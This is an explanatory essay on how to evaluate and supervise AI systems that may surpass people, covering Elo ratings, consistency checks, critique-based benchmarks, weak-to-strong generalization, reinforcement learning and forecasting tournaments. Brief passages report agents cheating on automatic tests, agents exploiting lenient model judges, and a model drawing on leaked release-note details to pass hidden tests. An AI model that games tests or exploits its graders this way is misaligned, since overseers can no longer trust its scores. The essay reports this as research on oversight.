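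Problems that are unsolved when a benchmark is built may be solved later. According to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Future models may train on these solutions, so a fair comparison will have to leave those problems out. Announcements of such proofs also tend to omit costs and failed attempts, and readers cannot calculate a success rate without knowing the failures.

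### Contests between systems

A contest can compare two players even if nobody could beat either of them, as long as there is a way to decide who won. The Elo formula converts a rating lead into an expected score, E. By this formula, KataGo's adversary is about 620 points ahead of KataGo. For a 400-point lead, E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 1 / 1.1, or 0.91. A draw counts as half a point, so a score of 0.91 could come from 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. Each further 400 points multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by ten, so an 800-point lead gives an expected score of 0.99.

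After a game, each player's rating changes according to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K(S − E)

where S is the actual score (1, ½ or 0) and K sets the size of the steps. If K is 20, a player with a 400-point lead gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat.

The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change the predictions. A rating of 3,500 therefore has meaning only relative to the other players in the pool. The scale has no natural zero and no score that represents perfect play.

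Even if a perfect player joined the pool, its rating lead would depend on the game as much as on the skill of the others. In noughts and crosses, a player who draws nine games out of ten against a perfect opponent and loses the tenth has an expected score of 0.45, which puts it only 35 points behind. In a game where the perfect player won every time, no finite lead would be large enough to match the results. An agent 400 points ahead of its nearest rival could be close to perfect or far from it, and its results against that rival would be the same in either case.

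Comparison with people also becomes unreliable when the agent's lead is large. An agent that wins 99 games out of 100 against a human champion is about 800 Elo points ahead, but if it wins all 100, the best estimate of its lead is infinite. Researchers can then compare the agent with people only through a chain of weaker programs, which assumes that each program's results predict how it would do against the others. That assumption failed for the adversary that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. And if all the programs in a pool share a weakness, as versions of KataGo did with large rings of stones, their ratings can keep rising without anyone noticing the weakness.

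Go's rules decide who has won. With essays or research plans somebody has to choose the winner, and the original problem of marking returns.

### Checking for contradictions

People can sometimes show that an agent has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If it calculates that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, and later that the same bridge can carry only 30, at least one of the figures is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They chose rules that people can state even when they cannot judge the answers, then searched for pairs of answers that broke those rules.

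They found violations in three fields. A strong chess program gave opposite evaluations to positions equivalent under the rules of chess. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse over time, although a record cannot get worse. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

Paleka and colleagues later applied the method to forecasting, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), and measured the size of a contradiction as the profit someone could make from it. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a candidate will win and a 60% chance that the candidate won't. A trader could sell the model a ticket on each outcome for 60 cents, with a dollar to pay on whichever ticket wins. The trader takes in $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever happens. In general, the profit from such a pair is

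|P(A) + P(not A) − 1|

with the trader buying both tickets instead of selling them when the probabilities add up to less than 1. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate when the results came in. That makes consistency a useful early sign of accuracy in forecasts that will take years to resolve.

Consistency is only a sign of accuracy, because an agent can be consistent and wrong. Someone who knows nothing about politics could give both candidates in every election a 50% chance, and a trader would find no inconsistency to exploit. If developers trained a model on these checks alone, it could learn to give consistent answers without becoming more accurate.

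The same check can compare different systems. Marro and colleagues paired answers to the same mathematical question, using only answers that no one had shown to be wrong, and had GPT-5.4 look for pairs that could not both be right. It found 160 among 3,779 pairs, or about 4%. The share was 14 to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% when both answers came from leading models. Marro and colleagues suggest that fewer errors go undetected as models improve, but the data are also consistent with leading models increasingly making the same mistakes.

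### Tests in which models write and criticise the questions

Marro and colleagues developed that comparison to check their larger proposal, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. The proposal relies on the fact that an error in a long proof can be very hard to find but easy to confirm. A person who could never verify 50 pages of mathematics may still be able to see that a counterexample refutes a lemma on page 31.

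In this protocol, a model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may challenge the answer as wrong or the question as badly posed, and a single successful challenge removes the question. This stops a model from winning with questions that nobody could answer. If the question survives, another model answers it, and the question's author either accepts that answer or points to a specific fault, which can be an error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check. If the author claims a fault, the two models debate it for up to five turns each, and uninvolved models act as judges. If the judges all agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise a person decides, looking only at the disputed claim, the evidence for it and the debate.

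Answers that survive count as correct, and the results go into a formula closely related to Elo's:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the strength of the model answering, α is the strength of the model that wrote the question, and δ is how much harder the question is than the ones that model usually writes. As with Elo, adding the same amount to every α and β changes nothing, so Marro and colleagues set the average β to zero.

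The experiments tested this method with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. The models wrote 352 questions, and each model answered those written by the other seven, for a total of 2,464 answers. Model use cost about $3,300, and people with postgraduate degrees in mathematics or computer science spent about 90 hours on the disputes.

The resulting scores predicted 92% of outcomes on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for a prediction based only on how often answers survived overall. The ranking also resembled those from three recent mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. This is encouraging, but it is not a very demanding check, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to GPT-5.2, and almost any reasonable test would put those two in the right order. A new benchmark is meant to tell the strongest models apart, and the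 top four here clustered together.

When Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with models, the ranking hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the test. GPT-3.5 could often tell whether an objection to a stronger model's proof was sound, although it could not have written the proof itself. People may likewise be able to judge objections to the work of future agents, if those agents surpass them in the same way. But none of the models had been trained to produce errors that a weak judge would miss, so the results do not show how well a judge would handle such errors.

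This approach works only if a wrong answer contains a fault that someone can point to and a judge can check from a short excerpt. Marro and colleagues call subjects where this holds witness-admitting. Mathematics and programming mostly qualify, since a bad proof has a false step and a faulty program fails on some input. But a poor research plan may have no false step. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, gave up too early on their ambitious ideas, and no single line of their papers would prove that this was a mistake.

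The test also depends on critics finding the errors in wrong answers. An answer that survives may be right, or every critic may have missed its error, and the results look the same either way. Marro and colleagues therefore dropped separate ratings for writing questions and criticising answers and combined them in α. Researchers can later run stronger critics on the same questions, and answers that count as correct today may then fail. The questions are limited too, because the model that writes a question must be able to answer it. A question that no model in the pool can answer could enter the test only if its writer's wrong answer fooled all the other models.

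### What an evaluator can certify

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a formal argument that applies to all these methods. The argument has two premises. The first is that everyone involved, whether judge or agent, sorts what it sees into groups of things it cannot tell apart. The second is that whatever it does depends only on the group. If P(s) is what a judge perceives when shown s, its verdict must have the form g(P(s)), and so

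if P(s₁) = P(s₂), then verdict(s₁) = verdict(s₂)

It follows that no test the judge can grade will reveal whether an agent draws a distinction that the judge does not.

Mahran illustrates this with worked solutions whose reasoning is either valid or flawed and whose final answer is a digit from 0 to 9. There are 20 possible solutions, but a judge who reads only the final answer can distinguish only 10. The judge shows an agent a solution and asks for one back that looks the same. An agent that reads the reasoning and one that ignores it can both pass every time, so the judge cannot tell them apart. But an agent that misreads 8 as 3 treats the two digits alike, so it will fail on one of them. A perfect record therefore shows that the agent sees at least as much as the judge, but not how much more.

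A second judge helps only by seeing something the first does not. The first judge here reads only the answers, so another who does the same would add nothing. Adding a judge who reads only the reasoning would let the pair separate all 20 solutions. This is a reason to be careful with panels of similar models. Mahran cites a study by Goel and colleagues in which AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

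The proof is short and hard to dispute if its premises are granted, but those premises are simplifications. Real perception is a matter of degree, and an agent whose replies vary at random can sometimes pass by luck. Mahran shows that if the judge can tell two inputs apart but the agent cannot, the agent's chance of passing both is at most ¼, and at most 4^(−m) if the judge tries each input m times. The guarantee also requires testing every case, which is impossible in practice.

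Tools change what an evaluator can certify. Mahran allows the evaluator to include its tools, so a mathematician with Lean counts as a single evaluator that can separate valid proofs from invalid ones, even when the mathematician alone could not. The theorem still applies to the mathematician and Lean together. Lean's result is the same whether a proof contains a new idea or repackages old methods, and whether or not the formal statement is the one Erdős intended, so the mathematician has to notice those differences.

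The theorem also allows people to recognise an agent that is better than they are. It limits the distinctions they can certify, and solving a problem takes much more than drawing distinctions. An agent can tell every input apart just by copying it back. To certify that GPT-6 Astra had settled problem 126, Adamczewski and Bloom had to be able to tell a proof from a non-proof, but they did not need to be able to find one themselves.

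Failure is much harder to interpret than success. A valid proof shows that the agent can solve the problem, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with a larger budget, different software or better luck. In the main Erdős run, Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, which counts as a failure in the official score because it exceeded the spending limit. It solved problem 548 in one attempt out of three, and an agent with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt will fail twice in a row 44% of the time.

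Repeated failure is better evidence, but often only slightly. Astra's 172 failures on the other problems average about three per problem attempted. An agent with a 63% chance of solving a problem would still fail three times in a row about one time in twenty, so three failures are strong evidence only against chances higher than that. Pooling the problems gives a tighter limit. A model whose average chance of success across the 68 conjectures was above 4.3% would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of failing them all. The four models that scored zero therefore probably had an average chance below 4.3%, though this applies only to a single $300 attempt at each problem, with a proof in Lean.

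## Whether human teaching caps an agent at human level

GPT-6 Astra settled conjectures that had been open for decades, even though language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Human teaching therefore doesn't cap an agent at human level on every task, but the reason is less obvious. A model that only copies people cannot surpass them, and pretraining is a kind of copying, because it rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever the writer put next. If writers make a certain mistake 30% of the time, a perfect copy of them also makes it 30% of the time.

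Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, made this objection exact. Suppose k experts answer questions and a model learns from all their answers. With unlimited data, the model that fits best reproduces the mixture

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model that draws its answers from this mixture gets the average of the experts' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. People mostly write about things they know, which may already give a model some advantage over the average writer.

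### Averaging out mistakes

The model does not have to answer in the same proportions as its teachers. It can give the most common answer every time, which amounts to taking a vote among them. Suppose three advisers answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Three advisers therefore reach 78% together, and eleven reach 92%.

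Voting does not remove mistakes that the advisers share. Suppose they all believe the same myth on 20% of the questions, and are independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time overall, but a vote of eleven is now right only 80% of the time, and adding more advisers will not raise that. Voting even lowers accuracy when advisers are wrong more often than right. If three independent advisers are each right 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 35% of the time.

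The temperature, τ, is a setting that controls how strongly a language model's output favours common answers. The chance of choosing an option with probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/τ). If three chess moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.25 changes them to about 87%, 11% and 2%. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most common move.

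Voting helps much more when the teachers know different things. Suppose each of ten specialists is always right in one of ten subjects and guesses evenly among ten possible answers in the other nine. On a test that covers the subjects equally, each specialist scores 19%. But on any question the right answer gets 19% of their combined probability and each wrong answer gets 9%, so a model that picks the most common answer scores 100%. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It depends on the guesses being evenly spread, but people who don't know a subject often share a misconception about it.

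Researchers tested this idea on chess, using about a billion games from the website Lichess. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500 on a scale similar to Elo. Each model had only 50 million weights and learned only to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It never received the rules or a view of the board. Each model then played 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

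At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. They surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This would be expected if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and occasionally make different blunders from one another.

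The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' choices were too alike. Random mistakes may explain the gap between a player rated 1000 and one rated 1500, but they do not explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied least in the 1500 set. This evidence is thin because there were only three models and the common positions came mainly from openings and endgames. The two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so a small model that is not given the board may be unable to exceed that rating.

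Averaging can take an agent past its operator, because an operator is one person who makes mistakes and has gaps in knowledge. But it does not explain Astra's proofs, because a vote among mathematicians will not produce a proof that none of them has found. Zhang and colleagues say their result offers no evidence of solutions beyond the reach of human experts.

### A weak supervisor and a stronger student

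Averaging out mistakes requires many teachers whose mistakes differ. A lone operator judging an agent's work tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake, and training on those judgements could teach the agent to make them too. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a weak model in place of the operator.

They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. A much larger model, the student, then trained on these labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with good teaching. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

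PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 72, the student has recovered 12 / 20 = 0.6 of the gap. This fraction is 0 for a student that copies its supervisor perfectly and 1 for one whose score isn't lowered by the bad labels.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language tasks, a student from the GPT-4 family typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. Recovery was only about 10% in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is worrying because training on human ratings relies on such predictions.

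A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal in pretraining, and the supervisor's labels mostly show it which task to do. The main danger is that the student learns to predict the supervisor's answers instead of the correct ones. Training on the labels rewards this, and with unlimited data the student would copy every mistake.

Suppose the scores of 60 and 72 come from 100 yes-or-no questions. The student might agree with its supervisor on 54 of the 60 questions the supervisor got right and 22 of the 40 it got wrong. The student would then have corrected 18 of the supervisor's mistakes, copied 22 and added 6 of its own, for a net gain of 12. If it had copied all 40 mistakes, it could not have scored above 60, however capable it was.

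Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have shared some mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct answers, which an operator may not have.

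An operator's consistent mistakes are the most dangerous, because the agent can learn them as a pattern, while random mistakes tend to cancel out. If an operator regularly prefers a confident answer to a correct one, training on those preferences will make the agent sound confident. The operator is also the person least likely to notice the copied mistake, since it looks right to them.

Burns and colleagues reduced copying by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added reward did not help in every case. Larger students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones.

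These results may not carry over to human supervisors. A small model's mistakes may be unfamiliar to a large one, but human mistakes are common in the text large models learn from, so future agents may imitate them much more easily. The students' training data also included many examples of people doing such tasks well, and no such examples would exist for a task that nobody can do.

Later theory supports the warning about copying. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the supervisor's quality and the training objective are the main limits on the student, and advises against training for too long on weak labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. The theorem uses a distance between probability distributions, and the same bound does not hold for ordinary accuracy.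 In the example above, the student and supervisor disagree on 24 questions, but the student gains only 12 points because 6 of its disagreements are mistakes.

Operators can ask another model to help them judge the agent's work. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) expect this to become necessary as tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. But they also warn of correlated errors when feedback no longer rests on independent evidence, and a helper that makes the same mistakes as the agent will not find them.

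### Whether automatic checks add ability

An automatic check can avoid the problem of a weak supervisor, because someone who could not write a program can still run tests on it. Reinforcement learning with such checks has made language models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at things they could already sometimes do.

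The doubt arises because reinforcement learning favours attempts that score above average. If every attempt at a problem fails a pass-or-fail check, none scores above average, so the model can learn only from problems it already solves some of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing trained models with their base models, the versions from before reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem with a success rate of p per attempt,

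pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example with two problems shows why k matters.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

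A model given many attempts may also guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school mathematics questions that it seldom solved. It also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model solves very rarely. At a success rate of 2%, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time. Training then seldom reinforces the right approach, while updates from other problems keep changing the model. The paper's remedy keeps the model close to its original behaviour on such problems. In a test with 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary training lost.

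Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that it does, at least on some puzzles that the base model had handled badly. But *MATH-Beyond* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts, found little evidence that longer training helps. Three models trained by reinforcement learning from the same small base model solved fewer than 10% of these problems. The paper suggests that base models can learn such solutions, but that reinforcement learning fails to find them. Yue and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every k.

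If the obstacle is finding a first success, partial credit should help. Sun, Cao and colleagues (*RL Grokking Recipe*, 2025) tested this on puzzles adapted from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions. Their starting model, with 4 billion weights, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training it with a pass-or-fail score made no progress.

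Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. Once this had led the model to solve a whole puzzle very occasionally, they switched back to pass-or-fail scoring. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. They tested how far such skills carry over on a separate set of tasks, in which models wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. Models trained on some of these tasks coped with harder versions and with new combinations of familiar skills, but did much worse when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

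Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further by controlling everything the model had learned beforehand. They trained a small model from scratch on simple rules for rewriting strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter in at most 256 tokens, and received credit only if the final letter was right. On the harder problems, writing out every step exceeded that limit.

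The model learned to combine steps, so with the two rules above it could replace "bae" with "a" directly. At the two hardest levels, the starting model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts, but the trained model found solutions within 16. Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with training only on successful attempts, which taught the model to copy every step of those attempts, including invalid ones. Reinforcement learning instead discouraged steps that were more common in failures.

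Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. The trained model correctly used a shortcut on 7 of 9 circuits, although nobody had shown it that shortcut and no training problem had required it. They conclude that reinforcement learning combines components already present in the starting model into procedures. But the length limit made these problems hard. With more tokens, the starting model might have solved many of them one step at a time, so whether the shortcuts are a new ability depends partly on that limit.

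In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (autumn 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues examined the internal activity of a model with 1.5 billion weights. After a short period of reinforcement learning, most of the change concerned formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the markers around a final answer. Artificially strengthening these features in the base model recovered about 80% of the gain from training.

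Much of that gain came from better formatting. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17.5% after training when only answers in the required format counted, but it changed much less when the researchers ignored format. Longer training did improve the mathematics, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30% to 41%. Du and colleagues also found that another base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 problems that it had got wrong on its standard attempt but solved after training. This is weak support for Yue and colleagues, because the base model already succeeded on about 24% of single attempts.

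Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a model on 120 harder problems from an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised its success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's token wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which was about 4% of the text. This combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain.

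The same study tested whether reinforcement learning merely makes likely solutions more likely. It did this to the base model directly, using a method that works like a lower temperature applied to long passages instead of single tokens. This helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the competition problems, so the trained model's choices contributed something beyond favouring solutions that were already likely. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of problems and the trained model 61.4%, so accuracy can improve without reducing variety as much as ordinary training does.

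The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' claim that short training with pass-or-fail scores mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It does not support the idea that the base model's abilities set a fixed ceiling. Sun and colleagues got past that level by giving partial credit, and the shortcuts in the rewriting experiment had not appeared in the model's earlier training. But all these experiments used fairly small models, and outsiders would need GPT-6 Astra's base model to run the same test on it.

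Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. As Yue and colleagues note, random typing would eventually produce a correct solution to any problem, so saying that a model "could already" solve something means little without a number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go, even though the random moves it began with could in principle have produced any game it later won.

An operator may not care whether the base model could already solve a problem, because training can make that ability usable. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts and the operator cannot tell which attempt is right, the solution is useless. If training raises the success rate to 90%, the agent can exceed its operator at that problem. Where the ceiling Yue and colleagues describe applies, it depends on the base model, not the operator.

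### Why cheap and quick checks matter

Learning by trial and error takes a very large number of attempts, and a person or a program has to score each one. Sun and colleagues' standard setup made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per update, so the 450 updates before the breakthrough took about 346,000 attempts, nearly all of them failures. An expert who spent five minutes marking each attempt would need 28,800 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Running test cases on short programs takes far less time.

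Delay is a separate problem, and hiring more experts does not solve it. Each update changes the model that makes the next attempts, so the updates must happen one after another. If each round of checking takes a day, 450 rounds take 450 days, even if a thousand people share the work, and they take 450 years if each score depends on a year's sales.

Programming has the further advantage that test cases give partial credit with almost no effort. In mathematics, a final answer is easy to check, but marking the steps that lead to it takes a lot of work. If answers are checked against a key, a person must already know the answers to the training problems, though what the agent learns may carry over to unsolved ones. A proof checker such as Lean's kernel needs only a correct statement of the problem, not a key.

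To score essays, advice or research plans, developers can use written criteria or a language model as a judge. Such judges are quick and inexpensive, but Yang and colleagues warn that their scores are only a proxy for the real aim, and that agents can learn to exploit the difference. In EdgeBench, agents cheated even on automatic tests with definite answers. A judge that overrates confident writing would be even easier to exploit, and a faster one would only help agents learn to exploit it sooner.

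This may help explain why agents do worse on tasks that depend on judgement. It is probably not the whole explanation, because such tasks also tend to be longer and less clearly defined, and agents have trouble with both.

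## How much room a task leaves above human skill

Even a perfect training signal cannot take an agent past an operator who already does the task as well as anyone could. How far an agent could go depends on the task ceiling, the best possible score:

room above the operator = task ceiling − operator's score

On most tasks, nobody knows the best possible performance, and it can't be inferred from a score that has stopped rising, because the agent may have stopped improving or the test may be marking good work as wrong.

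### When the test has a lower ceiling than the task

Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public Python projects, to compare models. The model is given the code and a description of the bug, and its fix counts only if it passes hidden tests taken from the fix that the project's own programmers made. Over six months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%.

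OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The most common flaw was tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair. For example, one problem was to make a diagram-drawing tool read the type labels in Python code. Its tests required a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the description, so a working repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for work that the description did not include, such as repairs to three faults when it covered only one.

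If models could pass those 82 problems only through luck or inside knowledge, the highest score possible without either was 418 out of 500, or about 84%. A model that scored 81% therefore had little room left to improve on the test, even if it still had much to learn about programming. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its chain of thought included a detail from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required.

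OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. It is therefore worth reading the problems agents still fail before concluding that they have reached the limit of a task.

### Games with and without room

In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. However much an agent learns, it therefore cannot beat an operator who never makes a losing mistake. It might still win more often than that operator against other people, by steering them into positions where they are likely to go wrong. How far an agent can surpass a human at checkers thus depends on the opponents as well as the rules.

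Nobody has solved chess, and handicaps are a better measure than win rates of how much room it leaves above human skill, because a program that already wins every game cannot win more. According to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people back ahead. Programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns. Alexander estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster.

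Go also had plenty of room above human skill, since AlphaGo Zero easily beat a program that leading professionals had never beaten. Both games still had much room for improvement after centuries of human study. These results show only the minimum, since a perfect player might be much further ahead.

### How chance hides skill

Chess involves no luck, but luck limits every forecaster. A common measure of error in forecasting is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7. A perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an expected error of

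0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Someone who says 0.6 has an expected error of

0.7 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.112 + 0.108 = 0.22

In general, someone who says q when the true probability is p should expect an error of

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

Only the second term depends on skill. Here, being wrong by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to an unavoidable error of 0.21.

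Such a small lead takes many questions to detect. The perfect forecaster's error is 0.07 lower when the event happens but 0.13 higher when it does not. After 100 independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster would be ahead about 12% of the time. Researchers would need about 660 questions for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Nobody knows the true probability p for a real election, so we can't tell how much of a forecaster's error was avoidable. Alexander reports that the Pro Forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13. That guess always has an error of 0.25, so the professionals' error was about 0.12. The same average error could leave no room for improvement or a lot. If every question had a true probability of 14% or 86%, chance alone would produce an error of 0.12, and the professionals would already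 be perfect. If a well-informed observer could have known nearly all the results in advance, almost all of the 0.12 would be avoidable.

In a 2010 study, Goel, Reeves and colleagues tried to estimate the share of chance. They found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, were only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for American football, and 6% more accurate for films' box-office takings. Reeves takes this as a sign that forecasters are near the limit. Alexander replies that football leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games unusually hard to predict. The simple model for films already included how many screens a film was showing on and how many people had searched for it. The Metaculus professionals also beat a constant forecast of 50% by about three times as much as the markets did in the sports data.

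Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%. To estimate how far, he uses three analogies with earlier advances, including the three pawns in chess. If a prediction market gives 50% to an event that will in fact happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average, depending on the analogy. He admits that the numbers are rough, and the chess analogy is particularly weak, because the room for improvement in a game without luck is poor evidence of how predictable elections are. But the results show how a very large lead in skill could look modest in any single forecast.

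### The claim that few tasks have much room

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" on which AI can "blow past human performance" as it did in chess. They attribute its success in chess to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest. In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a high "irreducible error", the error that chance makes unavoidable, and think people are already close to that limit.

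They offer forecasting and persuasion as examples. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", and are most confident of this when the humans work in teams, especially with "simple automated tools". They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They acknowledge that it is hard to make this precise, because one must decide how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or stating probabilities that are too high or too low.

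These predictions matter because Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be much easier to control if it is no more capable than people assisted by AI. A critic says in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been proved false or soon will be.

### Forecasting results in 2026

The forecasting prediction seemed likely to hold in the year they made it. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) found that leading models still forecast less accurately than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its Pro Forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

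An AI system then won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month tournament with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September 2026. AI systems also took second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions covered subjects such as data-centre restrictions, a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

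The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards being closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can update its forecasts every day over a person with a job. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compared AI's earlier successes in these tournaments to "exhibition results".

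ForecastBench compares AI systems directly with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41). This is weak evidence that the two are equally accurate, because detecting a small difference takes many questions. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions from them in autumn 2026.

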